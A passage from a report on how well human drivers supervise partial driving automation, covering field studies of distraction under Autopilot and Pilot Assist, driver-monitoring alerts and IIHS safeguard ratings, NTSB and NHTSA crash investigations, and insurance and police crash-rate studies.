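*Visual attention and steering wheel control* tested whether attention fades the longer automation runs, using recordings of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Glances down and towards the centre of the dashboard increased immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, and the share of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The vigilance decrement that psychologists measure in the laboratory takes minutes to develop, so it can't explain an immediate change. These owners seem to have treated switching on Autopilot as permission to do something else.

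### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

The Tesla owners had already formed their habits when MIT began filming them. To watch habits form, IIHS and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Some drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but doesn't steer. The others drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had taken both hands off the wheel (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*).

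IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at first about as likely to be disengaged with automation as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. Ian Reagan of IIHS said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) that they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The Pilot Assist results come from only ten people, who drove a Volvo.

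*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the Volvo sample to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A's data were largely the same as before. Group B drove after a software update that kept the automatic steering working on more stretches of road, and Group C drove after a second update that made the warnings more insistent. The table shows the share of highway driving time that drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

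| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the last two. Their caution seems to have worn off, but Group B's final figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in Group A's last two weeks was not statistically significant.

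Groups A and B were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it only in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, both groups were slightly less distracted with it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises the result more strongly, claiming that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist.

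Group C did most of the Pilot Assist driving, and its members were distracted for about a third of it from the beginning. Better steering software may be one reason, since it gives the driver less to correct. But the researchers also recruited people who drove more on highways for this group, and they changed the training. Groups A and B heard about the system's limitations, while Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. A sample of nine is too small to separate these influences.

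### Why the findings differ

The gap between Fridman's result and the others could come from the drivers, the car or how attention was measured. Tesla enthusiasts may well be more careful than Boston commuters in a borrowed Volvo, and Autopilot differs from Pilot Assist. But Morando and colleagues also studied Autopilot, using data from the same MIT programme, and still found that drivers looked away more. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how attention was measured.

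Both results can be true of the same driver. Someone on a familiar commute can read messages on an easy stretch, then look up and take over before the exit where the car always goes wrong. Researchers studying disengagements would record a timely response, while those studying glances would record a distracted driver. In DeGuzman's experiment, people also took over sooner when they could recognise a coming failure. Fridman's result is good evidence that drivers learn where a system is weak. It is much weaker evidence that they will respond to a hazard they have no reason to expect, such as a stopped lorry on a road where Autopilot has never failed.

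The car may still affect drivers' readiness over a longer period. Rei reports that Fridman's team suggested drivers may have performed well because they had learned the system's limits by using it, and because tricky situations were common enough to stop them trusting it too much. At the rates above, a driver met one about every 13 miles. If frequent tricky situations kept drivers ready, they will become less ready as the software improves, which is Bainbridge's argument again. Group C's behaviour fits that prediction, but the changes in training and recruitment make it weak evidence.

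### How a car checks on its driver

Manufacturers try to limit distraction with driver monitoring. No sensor can detect whether a person is thinking about the road, so engineers rely on signs of attention they can measure.

The oldest method uses a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel. A driver holding the wheel usually moves it a little, which the sensor registers. But a hand resting lightly on the rim may produce no torque, and a knee may produce enough to register. Some cars instead have a capacitive sensor, which responds to touch, so the driver needn't move the wheel. Neither sensor can detect whether the driver is looking at the road.

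Other cars use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. The camera can detect a driver who is looking at their lap while holding the wheel, which the steering sensors miss. It can fail if something covers the lens or the driver's face.

When the sensors detect no sign that the driver is paying attention, the car issues a series of alerts. The first is usually mild, to avoid annoying or startling the driver. Later alerts add sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down and then lock the driver out of the automation for a period or for the rest of the trip.

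*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in the 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot relied on torque, although the car also had a camera facing the driver.

| Stage | What the driver saw | What the driver heard | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, an instruction to turn it slightly, flashing blue light | Nothing | Kept driving |
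| 2 | Icon in red, faster flashing | One short tone | Kept driving |
| 3 | Red icon, faster flashing | Two short tones | Kept driving |
| 4 | Large red icon in the middle of the display | Continuous tone | Slowed down and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip |

The first stage could last 15 seconds, so a driver looking elsewhere at 70 mph could travel about 470 metres before hearing anything.

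### What drivers learn to do between alerts

Mueller and colleagues lent a Tesla with Autopilot to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system and recorded them for four weeks. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Only 72 alerts went beyond the first stage.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it made a noise. Video of the seconds around the first-stage alerts showed drivers paying less attention, though a company that tracked only escalated alerts would conclude they were paying more. By the fourth week, the share of that time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points. The share they spent looking away from both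 the road and the display had risen by 9 points, as had the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert stopped.

The alerts were a poor guide to attention. In about half of the first-stage cases that analysts could judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so the alert prompted something the driver was arguably already doing. Drivers could also silence the alert without looking up. They usually nudged the wheel, sometimes turned a dial on it, and in 126 cases used a knee or another part of the body.

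The first-stage alert drew drivers' eyes away from traffic because it appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77 percent of the ten seconds before an alert, but only 56 percent of the time during it. In the institute's summary, IIHS president David Harkey blamed the design, saying that people will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

Harsher measures may work better on the worst offenders. Four drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one of them caused 12. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver accounts for most of that decline, though Mueller and colleagues take it as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the message, hadn't understood it, or hoped Autopilot would still work.

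### Rating the safeguards

IIHS published its first ratings of driver monitoring in March 2024, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. It tested 14 systems from nine manufacturers and rated Lexus Teammate acceptable, the systems on the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya marginal, and the other 11 poor.

The engineers tried to fool each system by blocking the camera, covering the driver's face, and having the driver look down or let go of the wheel. In hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. No system detected all of these tricks. Ford's two systems came closest, because they reacted immediately to a covered lens or face, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens, and the Mercedes C-Class had no driver-facing camera.

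IIHS also set deadlines for responding to a disengaged driver. A car should alert the driver in two ways, such as by sound and light, within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind of alert or start slowing down within 20 seconds, and be slowing down by 35 seconds. It should then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of that drive. Seven systems took more than 15 seconds to produce the first double alert. Teammate was quicker, sounding an alert after 4 seconds and slowing the car after 16. Only General Motors met all the requirements for the final emergency stage.

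These deadlines would end a long lapse, but they don't guarantee that a driver will see a sudden hazard. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers hit the obstacle even though their car's reminders began well within 10 seconds. Better monitoring can shorten the time a driver is unprepared but can't eliminate it.

Some manufacturers were already changing their software when the ratings appeared, and IIHS expected rapid improvement. The two Tesla systems that IIHS tested predated a December 2023 recall, which followed a federal finding that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers engaged. Mueller and colleagues wrote that year that federal design guidance for such systems was almost a decade out of date, and that NHTSA was collecting data on how well commercial safeguards worked.

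The 2026 criteria for IIHS's main award cover crash tests, headlights and automatic crash prevention, according to its *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). They do not require a good safeguard rating, so a carmaker could advertise the award on a car with weak driver monitoring. IIHS may look beyond distraction next, since its researchers discussed plans related to detecting impaired drivers in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (2026).

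IIHS has not been entirely consistent about whether Level 2 systems improve safety. Motor1 reported that IIHS saw no safety benefit from combining automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, and saw more distraction. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), Harkey of IIHS said that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", but worried that they encourage distraction. Both statements could be true if the automation prevents some crashes and driver inattention causes others.

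### What the recordings miss

Participants know that they are on camera and probably behave better because of it. The Tesla owner who commented on Slashdot remembered the cameras perhaps 1 percent of the time, and paid extra attention then. Group C's drivers were distracted for a third of their time on Pilot Assist while being filmed, so filming doesn't keep everyone attentive. If it does make some drivers more attentive, the studies recorded less distraction than there is in normal driving.

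Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn on Pilot Assist first, as a precaution. Recordings would then show more phone use with the automation on, even though the automation didn't cause it. Researchers could test whether automation increases phone use by randomizing when the system is available, but then people would no longer be driving as they normally do.

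The video has gaps at times when drivers may be least attentive. Darkness and sunglasses hid many drivers' eyes, and Mueller and colleagues could not code glances in about a third of the first-stage alerts. The Volvo researchers discarded footage that was too dark, so sleepy drivers at night are probably underrepresented. Even clear video can't show what a driver expects, which mattered on the Volvo test track.

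None of these studies is large enough to measure crashes. The Drive noted that Fridman's data contained no crashes, and the three Volvo groups together used Pilot Assist for only about 31 hours. Near misses are more frequent than crashes but still rare, so researchers instead record where drivers look and whether their hands are on the wheel. These are indirect measures of danger, since a long glance at a phone on an empty motorway usually has no consequences.

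Research on ordinary driving links longer lapses of attention to a higher crash risk, which would make the short, frequent lapses that Tesla's alerts seem to produce safer than long ones. But IIHS points out that if lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use. The recordings don't show how frequent lapses must be for that to happen.

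## Crash investigations in which the human backup failed

Crash investigations provide detailed accounts of human backups failing, which the filming studies could not. Two American agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs individual crashes and determines their probable cause, but it can only recommend changes. NHTSA looks for defects across all cars of a given type and can force a recall. Both use the car's records of speed, steering, braking and alerts, which often show, to within a fraction of a second, when the driver acted.

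### A commuter who had corrected the same error before

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a man was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. About six seconds before the crash, the car began to steer left, out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and a left-hand exit. It no longer had a car ahead to follow, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died (NTSB, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator*, 2020).

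The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver did not brake or steer either, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. A game was running on his phone. Six seconds is more than twice the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection of experiments, so a driver who was watching the road could probably have steered back. The NTSB blamed both Autopilot, for steering into the triangle, and the driver, for failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the system. It also cited Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

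The driver already knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. The car's records show that it had steered towards the same triangle on 27 February, when he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it about two seconds later. Fridman's team credited such knowledge with keeping drivers ready, but it did not help this driver in March.

### A paid safety driver in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automation, and a safety driver sat at the controls. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

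The automation detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to act during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

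The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber tried to keep its paid safety drivers attentive by prohibiting phone use and filming them, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. Several months before the Tempe crash, Uber had stopped sending safety drivers out in pairs. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's automation was driving. The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against automation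 complacency as contributing factors. The crash shows that a rule against phones achieves little if nobody checks whether drivers follow it, but a single case is not enough to establish whether paid safety drivers do better or worse than owners.

### Two Fords that hit stationary cars

The NTSB's most recent findings concern two fatal crashes in early 2024, each involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. In this mode, a camera monitors the driver's gaze, and the car issues an alert after the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes records of one driver's gaze up to the moment of impact.

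That driver was heading east from San Antonio, Texas, just before 10 p.m. on 24 February 2024, at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda was stationary in the centre lane ahead, possibly because its driver, whose blood alcohol was four times the legal limit, had stopped there. The Ford sounded an alert 29 seconds before the crash because its driver was looking away from the road. It issued another alert 8 seconds before the crash, when it was roughly 270 metres from the Honda. In the last five seconds the driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He looked longer at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died.

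The monitoring software classified the Ford's driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a glance at the road, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds, so a driver could glance that briefly every five seconds and never get an alert. About two weeks later, the Ford's driver told the company that he had definitely been paying attention.

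The car did not brake because it had not identified the Honda as a hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because at long range the sensors may not distinguish a stopped car from a sign or a bridge. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The automatic emergency braking needs strong agreement between camera and radar, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to respond in such conditions. A car that brakes for every doubtful object will often brake unnecessarily. To avoid this, Ford and Uber both made their cars less likely to brake and relied on the driver to respond in the rare cases when the object was a real hazard.

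The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024 on a motorway in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and a second driver had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman using BlueCruise hit the second car at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. Both men died. The NTSB concluded that she failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by a phone. She had also relied too much on the automation and misused it. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

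Ford's design made speeding easier. BlueCruise operates in work zones, and its optional speed-limit feature lets the driver choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. A car travelling at 72 mph needs about two and a half times the braking distance of one at 45 mph. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the impact less severe. The driver-monitoring camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

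In both cases, a driver ahead of the Ford saw the stationary vehicles and avoided them. The San Antonio driver was controlling her speed by hand, and she changed lanes quickly but without jerking the wheel. The Philadelphia driver swerved past the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. In the Volvo test-track experiment, the car ahead also swerved around an obstacle. Comparing the drivers ahead with the Ford drivers favours manual driving only weakly, because investigators would never have heard of the drivers ahead if the Fords had stopped in time.

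Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. This does not contradict the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as its engineers intended and still allow a driver to look away for almost the whole journey. The NTSB asked Ford to make the camera detect repeated short glances away from the road, and to require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is. Drivers can currently turn that braking off and keep using BlueCruise.

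### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA has examined far more crashes than the NTSB, though in less detail. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, many of them marked by flashing lights, cones or illuminated arrows. By June 2022 it had found 16 such crashes (Krisher, 2022, *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*). In the crashes with video, the driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 250 metres. Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

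NHTSA then expanded the investigation, numbered EA22-002, to Autopilot crashes of all kinds. It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and excluded 489, some because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the data were insufficient. The 489 also included 75 crashes with FSD Beta, an early version of FSD, according to the crash table in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three categories.

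| Type of crash | What typically happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Low traction | The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| Accidental override | The driver switched off the automatic steering without realising it, and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |

All the fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and they killed 14 people. The true number may be higher, because NHTSA excluded four other fatal crashes in which it could not determine what had happened. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) therefore refers to "at least" 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

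For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in only 8. More than half the drivers therefore had at least five seconds, which is longer than the average takeover took in most experiments. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

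In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y on a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time. The NTSB had already investigated two fatal crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot went under a crossing lorry, one in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In 2020 the NTSB blamed the drivers, Tesla and lax regulation by NHTSA, according to Krisher. The Warrenton crash suggests that the problem persisted.

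NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did a lot of the driving but did too little to make sure the driver was supervising it. The drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". It also objected to the name "Autopilot" because the word suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors prefer words such as "assist". NHTSA's closing document described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do.

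In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V838) to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer whether the automatic steering was on. NHTSA closed its investigation, EA22-002, on 25 April 2024 and opened a follow-up, RQ24-009, the same day to check whether the remedy worked. In the opening notice, NHTSA cited crashes in cars that already had the remedy, and said that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it. No result of the follow-up has been widely reported, so it remains unclear whether the recall reduced crashes.

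### Warnings in the last second

A warning can compensate for an inattentive driver only if it comes early enough. In the 16 emergency-scene crashes, most of the Teslas gave a collision alert just before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact, which returned formal control to the driver too late for anyone to stop the car.

NHTSA has found a similar problem in its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which began with four crash reports and became an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. FSD uses only cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes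 described in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis found that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and suspected that Tesla's records had missed some crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it was analysing six more incidents that might be related.

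The latest known step is a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026. It suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they had to intervene. NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. Both delays reduce the time the driver has to react. Suppose a car is eight seconds from a stopped lorry when dust obscures its cameras. If the software takes five seconds to recognise the problem and one more to sound an alert, the driver has two seconds left. If it recognised the problem in one second, the driver would have six. A louder alert would not give the driver any more time.

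In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into reports that Teslas using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December 2025 and that the agency gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to respond. The investigation has apparently not led to a recall.

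Many drivers told regulators that the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Warning them would be hard in these cases. FSD can in principle detect that the sun is blinding its camera, but if it mistakes a red light for a green one, nothing would trigger an alert. The driver may have only a second or two to notice the error before the car enters the junction.

### Foreseeable misuse

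According to Ott, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This argument has some force because the drivers in several of these crashes were using phones or had been drinking, and the law held them responsible for the car. NHTSA said in 2022 that every car on sale required a human driver to be in control, and that all state laws made that driver responsible.

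In the same investigation, however, NHTSA wrote that misuse by a driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", as Krisher reported. Its reasoning is that if a manufacturer can predict that many people will stop watching, it should design the car for that. Engineers already design for other foreseeable mistakes, for example by making a car difficult to shift out of park without pressing the brake. By this standard, a car can be defective even if the driver broke the rules.

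The evidence on preventing crashes supports NHTSA's position. Participants in the Volvo experiment who took a class on the car's limitations still hit the obstacle, and the Tempe safety driver was a trained employee. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Krisher, noted that people can have a hand on the wheel and be completely disengaged from driving. More instructions are therefore unlikely to be enough. But design has limits too. The driver who hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia was drunk, which a gaze camera could not have changed, and a drunk driver in an ordinary car might also have hit them. For this reason, the NTSB repeated its call for all new cars to be able to detect drunk drivers and keep them from driving.

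### Drivers who override the automation

A human backup can also cause a crash by intervening when the automation is doing nothing wrong. In the accidental overrides in the table, the drivers intervened without knowing it. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot's steering switched off but its cruise control stayed on, so the car continued at speed with neither the driver nor the automation steering. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

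The design made such mistakes more likely. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off if the driver persisted, so even a small correction could end the automatic steering. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA said Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in driving. These crashes should count partly against the human backup, because the driver's action started them, and partly against how the car divided the work between itself and the driver.

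On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD engaged was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit in Katy, Texas. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using the automation. Electronic data showed that he had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

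Tesla had said much the same a few days after the crash. According to The Straits Times, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, wrote that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the impact. The recovered data supports Tesla on the main point, that the car didn't set that speed itself.

It is less clear why he pressed the pedal. He told police that he had passed out, but his phone contained searches about FSD being "not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. If he deliberately accelerated because he found FSD too slow, the crash in Katy is an example of a human overriding automation that was driving acceptably. If he lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, he did not decide to intervene. The Next Web reported that the NTSB had found the driver, not FSD, responsible for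 the crash, which overstates the NTSB's preliminary account. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't specify whether FSD was still steering when the car reached the junction.

The Katy crash also raises the question of whether a car should carry out every command from its driver. A human backup must be able to override the automation to correct its errors, but a driver's command can also be mistaken. Engineers could make the car block full acceleration towards a house, but the same rule might stop a driver from accelerating out of the way of a lorry. The choice depends on which error is more common, and one crash can't establish that.

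In the earlier algebra, failures to intervene lower *c*, the share of crashes prevented, and wrongful interventions raise *e*, the rate of crashes caused. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes and 111 accidental overrides show that both failures happen, but not at what rate, because nobody counted drivers' chances to make each mistake. The two groups also differed in severity, since none of the 111 overrides was fatal.

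### The successful catches that investigators never see

Crash investigations deal almost entirely with cases in which the human backup failed, however well drivers perform overall. If a driver notices that the car is heading for a barrier and steers away, there is no crash to report.

Crash investigations alone cannot show how often drivers miss the automation's errors, because they leave out the errors drivers corrected. In a hypothetical fleet of cars where the automation makes 1,000 dangerous errors and drivers correct 900, they miss one in ten. In a second fleet, where it makes 100,000 and drivers correct 99,900, they miss one in a thousand. Each fleet has 100 crashes, and an investigator reading the files would find the same inattentive drivers in both.

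The same problem affects NHTSA's finding that 82 percent of drivers braked late or not at all. Drivers who braked early usually avoided the crash and so were not in the sample. We should therefore expect a high percentage even if almost all Autopilot drivers pay attention. The estimate of how long hazards were visible is more informative, because it shows that drivers in many of these crashes had enough time to react. But investigators made that estimate afterwards, knowing where the hazard was, which a driver at night would not have known.

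Many crashes are also missing from the data. Tesla's cars generally send crash data to the company only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and NHTSA says airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. The data may also not arrive if the car's antenna breaks or there is no mobile signal. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The module that should have recorded what the Ford's sensors detected had saved nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. US law does not require carmakers to record such data, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require it.

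Even when a crash is recorded, the details may not be public. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported on three crashes in federal records, which are heavily redacted. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's low-visibility investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Outsiders often cannot check how long a driver had to respond or whether the car gave a warning.

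Fridman's study of Autopilot had roughly the opposite bias, because it examined only disengagements. The same population of drivers could produce both its perfect record and the failures in the investigators' files. To measure how often the human backup works, researchers would have to record every dangerous error by the automation, including those that drivers corrected without incident. Investigators know that the Mountain View driver corrected such an error in February 2018 only because he crashed in March.

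## Crash rates of cars with supervised driver assistance

Crash rates avoid the main weakness of crash investigations because their denominator includes the miles from all the trips on which nothing went wrong. The ideal test of whether Level 2 automation makes driving safer would compare the same people on the same roads with the automation on and off. In the earlier algebra, that means comparing *m*(1 − *c*) + *e* with *h*.

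*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of study. The first compares crash rates of cars that have a Level 2 system with those of similar cars that don't, but researchers don't know whether the system was on when a car crashed. The second compares crash rates with the system on and off, which usually requires data that only the manufacturer has.

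### Nissans and BMWs with and without Level 2

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared insurance claims for cars with and without driver assistance, using Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013–2017. HLDI gets its data from insurers that cover 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, reduced claims any further. BMWs and Minis with collision warning and emergency braking had 13 percent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, added no statistically significant benefit.

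A real benefit could easily go undetected in insurance claims. HLDI didn't know what kind of road a crash happened on, and most drivers use Level 2 systems only occasionally. If a system prevented a fifth of crashes while it was on, but was on for only a tenth of the driving that leads to claims, total claims would fall by 2 percent.

*Convenience or safety system?* (2024), by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, uses police reports from 17 states for 2013–2022. It covers only crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, in which a car hits the vehicle ahead or leaves its lane. It gives crash rates per mile on limited-access roads, where drivers are supposed to use these systems.

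In the initial results for the Rogue, front-to-rear crash rates were 49 percent lower with collision warning and emergency braking than with no crash avoidance features, 54 percent lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62 percent lower with ProPILOT Assist added. Rogues with ProPILOT therefore had a front-to-rear crash rate about 17 percent lower than Rogues with everything except ProPILOT. Lane departure crashes were 44 percent less frequent in Rogues with ProPILOT and lane departure prevention.

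But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT there, and below 37 mph it steers only when the car is following another vehicle. ProPILOT can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners must have been responsible. Headlights may explain part of the difference, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. But IIHS has found that better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent, too little to explain a 44 percent difference, so the owners probably differed too.

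For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane departures, because the cars with Level 2 also had a better system for preventing frontal crashes. She found no significant effect on any type of road.

Nobody has shown a safety benefit from two early Level 2 systems. IIHS president David Harkey concluded more broadly that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", which goes further than the evidence supports. The cars were five to eleven years old when IIHS published the results, and newer systems may do better.

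Lennox and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Exponent, were more favourable. They wrote that every statistically significant result in the literature showed fewer crashes with Level 2 systems, and they included HLDI's studies of BMW, Tesla and Audi. They and IIHS probably disagree about BMW because they used different comparisons. Lennox and colleagues describe a comparison with cars that had no Level 2 technology, whereas IIHS asked what Level 2 added to emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Lennox and colleagues also mention a study of General Motors' Super Cruise with the system on and off, but it had only eight relevant crashes, too few to detect a difference.

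### Emergency braking reverses the roles

The evidence that automatic emergency braking reduces crashes is much stronger than the evidence for Level 2 steering and speed control. HLDI's studies have generally found that features that warn the driver or intervene in an emergency reduce insurance claims, and reduce them further when combined.

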